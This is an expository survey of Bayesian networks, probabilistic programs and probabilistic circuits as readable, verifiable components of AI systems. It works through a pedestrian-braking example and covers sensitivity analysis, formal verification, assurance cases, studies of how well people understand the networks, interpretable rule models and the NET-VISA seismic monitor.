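# Bayesian networks and other symbolic models as readable parts of AI systems, and how much of a system must be verifiable

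## Background: symbolic models, neural networks and verification

A symbolic model describes its subject in explicit variables, rules or code that a person can read. Common kinds include Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs and decision diagrams (charts of successive tests that end in an outcome). Most of today's AI systems instead use neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of unlabelled numerical weights set by training. Some researchers propose building AI systems partly from symbolic models, so that engineers and regulators can inspect those parts and prove things about them. These designs usually still include neural networks, which handle images, sound and free text far better than hand-written models do. It remains unclear how much the symbolic parts can guarantee about the whole system, and how much of the neural networks someone must also verify before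 the system deserves trust.

### Bayesian networks and the braking example

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are variables, and each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

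P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The formula comes from the chain rule of probability, which splits any joint distribution into P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. If the list puts parents before their children, each factor can drop all the earlier variables except the parents, because a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga (2021) point out in *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization* that a full distribution over n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which soon becomes more than a computer can store, an expert can understand or anyone can estimate from a data set. Their small network for dementia risk, which links age, neuronal atrophy, stroke, dementia and paralysis, needs 11 numbers instead of 31. Anyone can look up one of these numbers, such as the 0.96 probability of dementia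 for a patient with both atrophy and a stroke.

An even smaller network can describe a vehicle that must decide whether to brake for a pedestrian. The network has three yes-or-no variables: whether a pedestrian is in the road, whether the camera detector reports one, and whether the radar does. Arrows run from the pedestrian variable to the two report variables, since a person in the road normally causes both reports. The figures are illustrative.

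| Variable | Parent | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | none | 1% |
| Camera detector reports a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | 95% if present (it misses 5%); 2% if absent (false alarms) |
| Radar reports a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | 90% if present (it misses 10%); 5% if absent (false alarms) |

The missing arrow between camera and radar represents the assumption that, once we know whether a pedestrian is present, an error by one sensor does not change the probability of an error by the other.

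Inference uses the two reports to compute the probability that a pedestrian is there, and the vehicle brakes when that probability passes a threshold its engineers have chosen. With three variables, inference takes a few multiplications. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast on every large network, although Mihaljević and colleagues write that several algorithms work well in many practical cases.

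The camera detector, a trained network that turns pixels into a report, is the system's neural component. The graph, its tables and the braking rule are symbolic. The radar uses conventional signal processing and belongs to neither group. Many detectors produce a graded score instead of a yes or no, and engineers can enter this score into the Bayesian network as soft evidence, meaning likelihoods instead of a fixed value. Grounding is the match between a variable and the thing in the world that its name refers to. Labeling a node "pedestrian" does not guarantee this match, because the detector may also respond to a life-size poster or miss a child on a scooter.

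Nothing inside the detector resembles the table above. An engineer can print every weight and still not know how the network will respond to a man pushing a bicycle. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the US Senate that deep learning systems are black boxes because people can examine their internals but cannot understand them (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

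The difference also affects maintenance. If the manufacturer fits a better radar, its engineers change two entries in one table and leave the rest alone. In a medical example from Reiter's *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, new data on how well one vaccine works against one Covid variant can go straight into the relevant part of a Bayesian model, and the model can include clinical trial results alongside patterns learned from records. Reiter also acknowledges the limits of Bayesian networks, calling it "stupid" to use one to find cats in pictures.

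### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution, which a user can then condition on observations. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) describes a simple way to get such a language: take an ordinary one and add an operator that draws samples. In simplified notation, the braking model takes four lines:

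```
pedestrian ~ yes with probability 0.01
camera     ~ yes with probability (0.95 if pedestrian, else 0.02)
radar      ~ yes with probability (0.90 if pedestrian, else 0.05)
observe camera = yes, radar = no
```

The first three lines generate imaginary road scenes when run forwards. The fourth keeps only the scenes that fit the sensor readings, and the share of these that contain a pedestrian is the answer. Practical languages come with inference algorithms that reach this answer without generating scenes one by one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the development of these languages from Church (2008) to later systems such as Stan, Pyro, Turing and Gen, which trade flexibility against speed in different ways.

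For three fixed variables, the program adds nothing to the network, but it is useful when the number of objects is unknown. Slides by Russell (2023), in *Safe AI*, contain a short program for detecting fake accounts. In this program, the number of people is random, an honest person has one login, a dishonest person has many, and logins with the same owner recommend each other far more often than logins with different owners do. Given a record of recommendations, inference can identify who probably owns each login. A single fixed graph cannot express this model because the set of nodes changes with the number of owners and logins.

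### Reading, explaining and verifying

People often praise symbolic models as "interpretable" or "transparent", words that can mean three different things. The first is that someone can read the model, which means knowing what each variable and number stands for. The second is that someone can explain a single decision, for example that a vehicle braked because its camera reported a pedestrian, although its radar did not. The third is that someone can verify a property, for example that the vehicle brakes whenever both sensors report a pedestrian.

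A model that people can read may still be hard to understand. Mihaljević and colleagues recount that MYCIN, an early medical advice system, consisted of logical rules anyone could inspect, but experiments showed that the rules alone did not give medical students explanations they could understand. Reiter calls Bayesian networks transparent but not intuitive, since the arithmetic is visible but most people struggle to follow probabilistic reasoning of any complexity. Large rule sets are also hard to understand as a whole because nobody can keep thousands of lines in mind at once, though a single prediction may depend on only three or four rules and be easy to explain.

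Models that aren't readable can also be explained. Engineers routinely explain neural networks after the fact, for example by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Mihaljević and colleagues warn that such explanations are often unfaithful to the network.

Verification means showing that a component meets its specification, a precise statement of what the component must or must not do. The evidence can be a proof that covers all inputs in a stated set, or a statistical bound, such as a miss rate below 5% with 99% confidence on roads like those in the test. These support very different claims, so a report of successful verification is worth little unless it states which one was used. Neither requires a person to understand the component, so a proof can cover a neural network that nobody can read. Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either, since someone can read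 every table of a Bayesian network and miss a wrong row. In some designs, the only part that needs full trust is a checker, a small procedure that accepts or rejects what another component produces. Russell's testimony describes software that comes with a proof of its own safety, which the hardware checks before running the software.

A verified system can still do harm if its specification is wrong. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, therefore treats defining a system's purpose as a separate field of work from assessing whether the system works as specified.

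### From expert systems to deep learning and back

The rule-based expert systems of the 1980s were among the first commercial uses of AI. Engineers wrote specialists' knowledge as readable if-then rules, but the rules handled uncertainty poorly. Russell (2022) recalls in *If We Succeed* that some systems attached numbers to rules and combined them by ad hoc methods. Probability theory replaced those methods, largely because Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks, which Pearl described in a 1988 book. Engineers and scientists later used the networks to model or monitor jet engines, Mars rovers and intensive-care protocols. Probabilistic programs extended the range of applications. The new monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty began, by Russell's account, as a program that took a few minutes to write, and in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of random variables.

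Deep learning then became the main approach in much of the field. Developers trained one large network from input to output instead of designing parts and joining them, and got much better results in speech recognition, translation and vision than the older methods had. Some systems kept part of the older structure. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2017, searched a tree of possible moves in the traditional way and used neural networks to choose branches and judge positions.

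Symbolic models came back into discussion mainly because of safety concerns. An attacker can make an image classifier output any label by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Russell's group showed that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using a legal but unusual style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. The programs' high average performance had hidden a serious weakness, and nobody could have found it by reading their weights. Researchers have proposed several responses to this kind of failure. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Cynthia Rudin argues that black boxes are unnecessary. Guaranteed safe AI, as summarized on FAR.AI's page *Stuart Russell*, combines a world model (a model that predicts what would happen after a given action), a safety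 specification and a verifier. *Basis A Programming Languages Take on Principled Foundations for AI* (2026), a talk at the programming-languages conference POPL, presented probabilistic programming as one building block for a more principled alternative to opaque methods.

### Russell's "well-founded" AI

Russell has made the broadest case for rebuilding AI on such foundations. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for the programme that funds the work, he defines a well-founded system as one that people can understand rigorously, including "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". His Senate testimony sets out two more technical conditions. The system must build on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as logic or probability, in which every expression has a definite meaning. Engineers must also be able to derive the properties of the whole from its components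 and how they fit together. This second condition calls for something like contracts, which guarantee that a component's output has a stated property whenever its input meets a stated assumption. A contract for the camera detector might guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in dry daylight, without covering fog.

Russell's argument concerns both assurance and capability. On assurance, he compares AI with aeronautics and nuclear engineering, where designers understand each part and can usually predict the effect of a change. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he adds that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and it is hard to see how they could do so for a system whose principles of operation nobody knows. On capability, he holds that general-purpose AI must know things and reason with that knowledge,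 and that networks trained end to end need too much data and generalise poorly. In 2022 he thought it likely that within a decade the field would return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw perception.

The capability argument has weakened. The 2023 testimony cites multi-digit addition as something language models still could not do, and they have since gone far beyond it. The need for knowledge does not by itself favour explicit models either, since a network can learn a good deal of physics from text. The assurance argument does not depend on what networks can do or learn, because a black box remains opaque however capable it becomes, and a regulator would want to know more about a more capable one.

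The programme began ambitiously. In October 2022 Russell's Berkeley centre, CHAI, held a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, where 51 attendees worked on a research agenda for verifiable, well-founded systems (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). The workshop page mentions a possible grant programme of up to $40 million and includes the question of what such systems still lack to reach general intelligence (CHAI, *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*). The group could also build on earlier work, including its own probabilistic language, BLOG, whose publications from 2013 to 2017 are listed on the site *Bayesian Logic*.

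The published results since then are narrower. The funder's page, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, lists five papers from 2023 and 2024. One of them, SMCP3, uses probabilistic programs to propose candidate samples, which an inference algorithm then weighs. Another trains a neural network to write programs by repeatedly editing their syntax trees, and a third finds evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead. The dblp bibliography *Stuart Russell 0001*, which runs to the end of 2025, adds a 2023 paper on composing robotic systems through contracts, the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, and a method for reading logical propositions out of a language model's internal state. Judging by their titles, none of these papers presents a general-purpose agent built on probabilistic programs, and many study existing neural networks. The case for well-founded AI is therefore still mostly an argument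 about what such systems would allow, with working examples only in limited domains.

### What stays neural

Neural networks still do three jobs in these systems. They turn raw input into variables, as the camera detector does. They speed up or replace inference, for instance by making proposals that a slower, exact procedure weighs or checks. They also write the symbolic model, as when a language model translates an English description into a probabilistic program. *Provably safe systems* (2023) recommends pairing this approach with formal verification, and *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses it to produce models on demand.

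A system's neural share, meaning how much of it rests on neural components, depends on the measure. The braking network's tables hold five independent numbers, while a camera detector may have millions of weights, so the vehicle's decision system is almost entirely neural by size. The neural share of decisions is the fraction of cases in which a different camera report would have changed whether the vehicle braked. The neural share of risk is the part of the collision probability that comes from the detector's errors. These three figures can differ widely. The share of risk matters most for safety but is the hardest to estimate.

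## What can be checked in a Bayesian network

### Working out a probability by hand

Every probability a Bayesian network produces comes from multiplying and adding numbers in its tables, so an inspector can redo the calculation and dispute any number in it. The braking network is small enough to check with pencil and paper. The inspector can imagine 10,000 moments of driving and count how many fit the sensor reports at each step.

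| Reports so far | Moments with a pedestrian | Moments without | Table entries used | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% present | 0.01 |
| Camera alarm | 95 | 198 | 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 0.32 |
| Camera and radar alarms | 85.5 | 9.9 | 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 0.90 |
| Camera alarm, silent radar | 9.5 | 188.1 | 10% misses, 95% correct silence | 0.05 |

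The probability in each row is the count with a pedestrian divided by the sum of both counts. A camera alarm alone raises the probability to only 0.32 because pedestrians are rare, so the 198 false alarms outnumber the 95 correct ones. Someone who thinks 0.32 is too low can dispute only three entries. The 1% may be wrong for a street beside a school, or the 2% may come from footage shot in good weather. The two radar rows also depend on there being no arrow between the sensors, since they use the same 5% and 95% whether or not the camera has raised a false alarm.

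The braking rule adds one more number, the threshold. Suppose the engineers set it at 0.03. This treats a collision as about 32 times as bad as a needless stop (0.97 divided by 0.03), and an inspector may well object to that figure. The vehicle then brakes when only the camera raises an alarm, because the probability is 0.05, but not when only the radar does, because the probability is 0.009. The radar therefore never changes the decision while both sensors are working, so the system's neural share, measured by decisions, is 100%. The tables are easy to read, but hardly anyone would notice this without working through the cases.

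### What the graph implies before any data

A missing arrow is a claim that two variables do not influence each other directly. A rule called d-separation lets us turn these claims into a full list of which variables are independent once we know certain others. To apply it, we check every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and use three patterns of arrows to determine whether the path is blocked.

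In a chain A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path between A and C. The dementia network from Mihaljević and colleagues has an arrow from age to stroke and another from stroke to paralysis. Learning that a patient has had a stroke raises the probability of paralysis from 11% to 75%, and also learning the patient's age doesn't change that probability.

A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way. The braking network is a fork with the pedestrian in the middle. When we don't know whether a pedestrian is there, a camera alarm raises the probability of a radar alarm from about 6% to 33%. Once we know that a pedestrian is there, the probability of a radar alarm is 90% with or without a camera alarm.

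In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is instead blocked until someone observes B or one of its descendants. Suppose the engineers add a node for a life-size poster beside the road, with an arrow to the camera report. Posters and pedestrians are independent until the camera raises an alarm, when they become dependent because each is a possible cause of it. If a poster sets off the detector 60% of the time, learning after an alarm that there is a poster cuts the probability of a pedestrian from 0.32 to about 0.016. This effect is called explaining away, and Butz, Hommersom and colleagues give it as one reason why people find Bayesian networks counter-intuitive.

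Two variables are independent, given what we know, if every path between them is blocked, a condition called d-separation. Mihaljević and colleagues note that every independence found this way holds in the distribution, but the numbers in the tables may create others that the graph does not show. An inspector should therefore look hardest at the absent arrows, because they are the source of the independences the graph guarantees. In a large network it also helps to know a variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once the values of these are known, no other part of the network can affect the variable.

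Engineers can test such claims against recordings. Human labellers first mark the moments when the road was empty. According to the braking graph, both sensors should raise false alarms together in 0.1% of those moments (2% × 5%). A clearly higher figure means that an arrow is missing or that the sensors share a cause of failure, such as heavy rain.

When the arrows also stand for causes, the graph can predict the effect of an intervention. To model one, we remove the arrows pointing to the variable being forced and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If a technician plugs in a device that makes the camera report a pedestrian, the probability of a pedestrian stays at 1%, whereas a report the camera produces on its own raises it to 32%. Data alone may not settle which way the arrows should point. With suitable tables, the chain camera → pedestrian → radar gives the same probabilities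 as the fork for anything we might observe, but it implies that tampering with the camera changes whether a pedestrian is in the road. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), caution that the arrows in a network learned from data often indicate dependence and not a definite cause.

### Sensitivity analysis

The numbers in the tables are estimates, so an inspector will want to know how much an answer would change if one of them were wrong. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, prove a convenient fact about this. If x is any single table entry, and the other entries in its distribution adjust in proportion so that they still add up to one, then every posterior has the form

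(αx + β) / (γx + δ)

with four constants. The reason is that the probability of a complete assignment is a product in which x, or a linear function of it, appears at most once. Adding up such products gives a linear function, and a posterior is one such sum divided by another.

If the camera's false-alarm rate is x, the probability of a pedestrian after a camera alarm is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.99x), which is 0.32 at x = 2% and 0.16 at x = 5%. Lowering the detection rate from 95% to 90% has much less effect. At x = 2%, it lowers the probability only from 0.32 to 0.31. Missed pedestrians still matter, because when the camera gives no alarm, the same change doubles the probability that someone is in the road, from about 0.05% to 0.1%. A sensitivity analysis therefore has to cover each combination of reports that the vehicle may receive.

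It should also cover the decision. With a silent radar, the probability after a camera alarm falls below the 0.03 threshold once the camera's false-alarm rate exceeds about 3.3%, so at 5% the vehicle would no longer brake on the camera alone. Lowering the radar's miss rate from 10% to 5% has the same effect, because the radar's silence then becomes strong enough evidence to outweigh the camera's alarm. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) examines the general question of how far a table can change before any decision changes, for networks in which one variable is the sole parent of all the others, as in the braking example.

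Doing all this by brute force is slow, because it means varying every entry and rerunning the network, thousands of times in all. Methods before Kjærulff and van der Gaag's still needed three runs for each entry. Theirs computes the constants for every entry in three passes through the network, one inward and two outward. The advantage shrinks when several entries vary together, because with n entries the numerator and denominator can each need 2ⁿ constants.

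In *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2021) apply tools from formal verification to that harder case. They translate the network into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and leave the doubtful entries as unknowns. A model checker then divides the possible values into regions that are safe, unsafe or undecided. In their example, a farmer tests a cow for pregnancy with a urine test and a blood test. If both are negative, the cow is still pregnant with probability 0.45, and the farmer wants this below 0.2. With an older tool that alters one entry at a time, the options are to cut the urine test's miss rate from 36% to 11% or the blood test's from 27% to 8%. The map of regions includes less drastic options, and by the same arithmetic two tests that each miss 17% would meet the farmer's target. Salmani and Katoen report that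 their prototype can handle several hundred unknown entries.

Researchers have disagreed about whether real networks are sensitive to errors in their tables. Experiments in 1996 suggested that they are not. Kjærulff and van der Gaag reply that those experiments averaged over many cases, which hides large changes in individual cases, and they cite a 1999 study with real patient data that found high sensitivity. It is safer to run a sensitivity analysis on each network.

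### Proving rules about decisions

Sensitivity analysis deals with probabilities, but a specification is often a rule about what the system does. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) describes a way to prove such rules for all inputs. The method first compiles the network and its threshold into a decision diagram that gives the same yes or no as the network for every input. It then rewrites the diagram as a Boolean formula and adds the negation of the rule. A standard solver searches for an input that satisfies both. If none exists, the rule is proved; otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample.

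For the braking network with a threshold of 0.03, the diagram reduces to a single test of whether the camera reports a pedestrian. The rule "if both sensors report a pedestrian, brake" passes, but the rule "if the radar reports a pedestrian, brake" fails. The counterexample is a case where only the radar reports a pedestrian, which is what happens when the camera misses someone the radar detects.

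Stepka and colleagues also check monotonicity, meaning that raising an input never changes the decision and then changes it back. In their loan example, a better credit score may turn a refusal into an approval, but an even higher score must not turn it back into a refusal. The solver looks for a violation, which is any three increasing scores that produce approval, refusal and approval, or refusal, approval and refusal.

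Checks of this kind can take a great deal of computation. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) shows that deciding whether a network is monotone is complete for a complexity class called coNP^PP. Roughly speaking, even a computer that could do inference instantly would still face a hard search over all combinations of inputs. The check is still useful in practice, and it found a violation in a real cancer network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) shows that checking robustness, or how far an answer can move when its inputs shift slightly, is at least as hard as a family of counting problems. An efficient procedure does exist for tree-shaped networks of yes-or-no variables.

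### What makes exact inference expensive

All these checks rely on exact inference, which is NP-hard in general. Mihaljević and colleagues note that approximate inference is also NP-hard in the worst case. One approximate method draws random samples and keeps only those that match the evidence. It discards most of its samples when the evidence is rare, and a vehicle's most dangerous moments tend to be rare. Weighting the samples helps, but the result is still an estimate with some error.

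These hardness results describe the worst network of a given size. The computation needed for a particular network depends mainly on its treewidth, which measures how far its graph is from being a tree. The standard exact method removes variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies all the tables that contain it and sums over its values, which leaves a new table over the variables that shared a table with it. This new table may be larger than any of the old ones. Treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest table the multiplication builds when variables are removed in the best possible order. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the number of operations grows roughly as n × 2^(w+1), which is linear in the number of variables but exponential in treewidth.

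The braking network has treewidth 1, and attaching a hundred more sensors to the pedestrian node would not change that. Adding a weather node with an arrow to every sensor would raise the treewidth only to 2. But a road map divided into 50 by 50 cells, each depending on its neighbours, has a treewidth of at least 50, so the largest table would have more than 10¹⁵ entries.

An inspector can therefore calculate a limit on running time before a vehicle leaves the factory. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but any order gives an upper bound on the computation needed, and Mihaljević and colleagues report that simple greedy choices tend to work well.

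### Probabilistic circuits

Engineers can also do the expensive part in advance, by compiling the network into a probabilistic circuit. This is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that computes any of a whole family of answers. The circuit for the braking network is

```
  present × 0.01 × (0.95·cam + 0.05·no_cam) × (0.90·rad + 0.10·no_rad)
+ absent  × 0.99 × (0.02·cam + 0.98·no_cam) × (0.05·rad + 0.95·no_rad)
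```

Each name is set to 0 if the evidence rules out that value and to 1 otherwise. For a camera alarm with no radar reading yet, only `no_cam` is 0, and the circuit gives 0.0095 + 0.0198 = 0.0293, the probability of a camera alarm. Setting `absent` to 0 as well leaves 0.0095, and dividing this by 0.0293 again gives 0.32. Each evaluation takes 19 additions and multiplications, whatever the evidence.

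This shortcut works only if the circuit has the right structure. Three conditions matter most.

| Condition | What it requires | In the braking circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposability | The parts of each multiplication concern different variables | Pedestrian, camera and radar each have a factor of their own |
| Smoothness | The parts of each addition concern the same variables | Both lines mention all three variables |
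| Determinism | For any complete assignment, at most one part of each addition is above zero | One line needs a pedestrian, the other an empty road |

If a circuit is decomposable and smooth, it can compute the probability of any set of observations in one pass, and therefore any posterior in two, so the time is linear in the size of the circuit. When a variable is unobserved, the circuit sums over its values. Decomposability lets it do this separately inside each factor, and smoothness ensures that no branch leaves a variable out of the sum.

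If determinism also holds, one pass can find the most probable complete assignment by taking the larger value instead of adding. After a camera alarm, the most probable assignment is an empty road with a silent radar, even though there is a 32% chance of a pedestrian. The most probable assignment is therefore a poor basis for braking, but it suits diagnosis. For a patient with paralysis, the dementia network's most probable explanation is that the patient is 65 or over and has had a stroke, but has neither neuronal atrophy nor dementia. Finding the most probable values of only some of the variables can remain hard even when all three conditions hold.

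A simple program can confirm decomposability and smoothness in one pass through the circuit. Determinism is harder to test afterwards, so compilers usually build it in. Inference can still require a lot of computation, because a network of high treewidth may compile into an enormous circuit, though the circuit can be far smaller than the treewidth suggests if the tables contain many zeros or repeated values. Engineers learn the circuit's size before the system ships, while they can still simplify the model.

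### Assurance of systems built on Bayesian networks

Regulators of aircraft and similar products expect an assurance case, an organised body of evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems* (Douthwaite, 2018), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with the defence company BAE Systems, examines how to build such a case for a Bayesian network. It reports that engineers had used these networks in medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicle navigation, but that nobody had published an account of one in a directly safety-critical role, which suggests that readability alone had not been enough for that use.

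Standards for conventional software assume that the behaviour to be checked is in the code. But a vehicle can misbehave because a probability in its Bayesian network was estimated from poor data, even if the inference code is flawless. Douthwaite therefore sets separate verification objectives for the data, the model, the algorithms and the way the system is operated. Sensitivity analysis helps to identify the variables that matter most to safety, which need more evidence and tighter statistical confidence. Douthwaite's thesis includes a case study that tries out the approach on ALARM, a well-known network for monitoring patients in intensive care.

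In the braking example, the requirement might be to show that the camera's false-alarm rate is below 3.3%, because the vehicle brakes on a camera alarm alone only if it is. If a test on 1,000 independent scenes without pedestrians produces 20 false alarms, the rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, which narrowly meets the requirement. This result applies only to roads like those in the test and assumes that the pedestrian node is well grounded.

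Six years after Douthwaite, Stepka and colleagues still describe Bayesian networks as underused in clinical practice. They add that AI has no widely accepted certification scheme like those in the car and aerospace industries. The mathematical tools for checking Bayesian networks are therefore much more developed than any established procedure for using those tools.

### Whether people understand the networks

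Most people seem able to understand the basics of Bayesian networks. Babakov and colleagues gave a short introduction and a quiz to 124 members of the public, all with at least some college education. About 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow, but only 65% could pick out an example of a node. Half of the participants got all five questions right.

Reasoning with a network is harder. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested 124 people from the UK on two small networks of yes-or-no variables, after another 55 had dropped out, run out of time or failed the tutorial. One group saw only the standard display, and three others also got explanations in words, in coloured and animated diagrams, or in both. The explanations raised scores by between 0.21 and 0.51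 marks per one-mark question when people were asked how much an observation mattered, along which paths, and how it interacted with other observations. They did not help when people had to trace how a new piece of evidence would travel through the network, which is what an inspector does when asking "what if?" However, the participants had little training and could not enter evidence or look at the tables. Nyberg and colleagues also cite research in which even experts could not predict how evidence would pass through a long chain of tables.

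Several other studies measure how well people feel they understand, which is weaker evidence. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people a network about a homicide along with four kinds of explanation. Eleven said the plain network gave them the most insight, and 13 could draw no conclusion from one of the explanations, a table with several levels of detail. In Babakov and colleagues' study, most participants said a step-by-step explanation helped them and increased their trust. However, the researchers had removed everyone who scored below four out of five on the quiz, among others, so the ratings come from the 88 people who remained and leave out those who understood least.

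An explanation can also misstate the model. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) presents the method that Babakov and colleagues used, which puts the strongest lines of reasoning into sentences. In the paper's trial, 21 people with technical backgrounds rated it 4.1 out of 5 for understanding, against 3.2 for a plain statement of the result. But probabilities reconstructed from these lines of reasoning differed from the network's by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, several times the braking threshold of 0.03. The method also becomes slow beyond about 20 nodes. Stories may be no better than direct explanations. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) compared the two as text accompanying causal graphs in an experiment with 240 people. The story version scored higher on accuracy, but the main analysis was compatible with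 anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

People do better when software handles the arithmetic. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave 59 people two and a half hours for each of three difficult problems. Those who learned to build a Bayesian network with a software tool earned 48% of the marks on the explicit questions, against 20% for those with general training in probability. The network group had also received more training, three and a half hours instead of one and a half. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, found a larger advantage for 25 teams using the same tool over 58 individuals without it. On the first problem the teams averaged 7.4 points out of 13 and the individuals 3.5, but the design cannot separate the benefit of the network from that of working in a group.

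Korb and colleagues compare the tool to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly but cannot check whether they were the right ones to enter. Judging that is the inspector's main job, and these studies hardly address it. None of them measured how many people could find a wrong table entry or a missing arrow in a network.

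## How well symbolic models perform, and whether they stay readable when large

Even when engineers can prove things about a Bayesian network, they will choose a neural network if it does the job much better. Whether the neural network is much better depends mostly on the data. Symbolic models do well where people already know which variables matter, and badly where the input is photographs or free text. Researchers disagree about whether a symbolic model large enough to compete on photographs or free text would stay readable.

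### Data with meaningful columns

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability when the data is a table whose columns have plain meanings, such as age or number of past arrests. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data properly, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few columns.

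Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the formula secret. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin's group is extending, found an alternative with three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. Short rules also need fewer inputs, which leaves less room for clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

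CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, a rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Problems like this remain hard in the worst case. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often need more computation and more expert time than black boxes do.

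COMPAS is a limited test of whether rules can match complex models, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The Florida comparison shows that the courts gain no accuracy from a long secret formula, but it did not include a neural network. Rudin also cites broader comparisons on reoffending, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate for many types of crime. This may be partly because whether someone is arrested again depends on a great deal that the data do not include, which leaves little for a complex model to find.

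Readable models can end up more accurate than black boxes. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained far more by interpreting its results, which exposed faulty data and false assumptions that it could then correct. By 2018 she had worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, justice, energy and finance and had found none that needed a complete black box. She suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well an interpretable model performs.

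All of this assumes that each input column has a meaning people can understand. That is true of the vehicle's camera report but not of the pixels behind it, so Rudin's argument supports using an explicit rule for braking but gives little reason to replace the neural detector. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and proposes building some forms of interpretability into vision models.

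### Detecting nuclear tests

The monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty is a harder test, because nobody knows in advance how many events there are. About 120 seismic stations around the world report "arrivals", moments when the ground shook more than usual, and as many as 90% of these are false. A central program must work out which arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion. The program in use when the project began missed nearly a third of the events in the size range that matters, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its output.

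*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) replaced that program's rules of thumb with an explicit probability model whose main assumptions fit in a short table.

| Part of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| How often events occur | At random, 4.6 times an hour on average worldwide |
| Where they occur | 99.9% follow a map of past events; 0.1% are spread evenly over the Earth |
| How large they are | Each step up in magnitude makes events ten times rarer |
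| Which stations detect them | The probability depends on magnitude, depth and distance, separately for each station and type of wave |
| False arrivals | Each station has its own rate |

Inference then looks for the set of events that best explains every arrival at every station. It also takes into account which stations detected nothing, much as the vehicle's network treats a silent radar as evidence against a pedestrian. The classical methods located an event using only the stations that had detected it.

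On seven days of data the model had not seen, NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program without reporting more false ones. Arora and colleagues used the analysts' final bulletin as the standard. They also found events that the analysts had missed but other seismic networks had recorded, so comparison with the bulletin may understate NET-VISA's accuracy. However, the older program was a hand-tuned heuristic, and the result does not show how a neural network would have done with the same arrivals.

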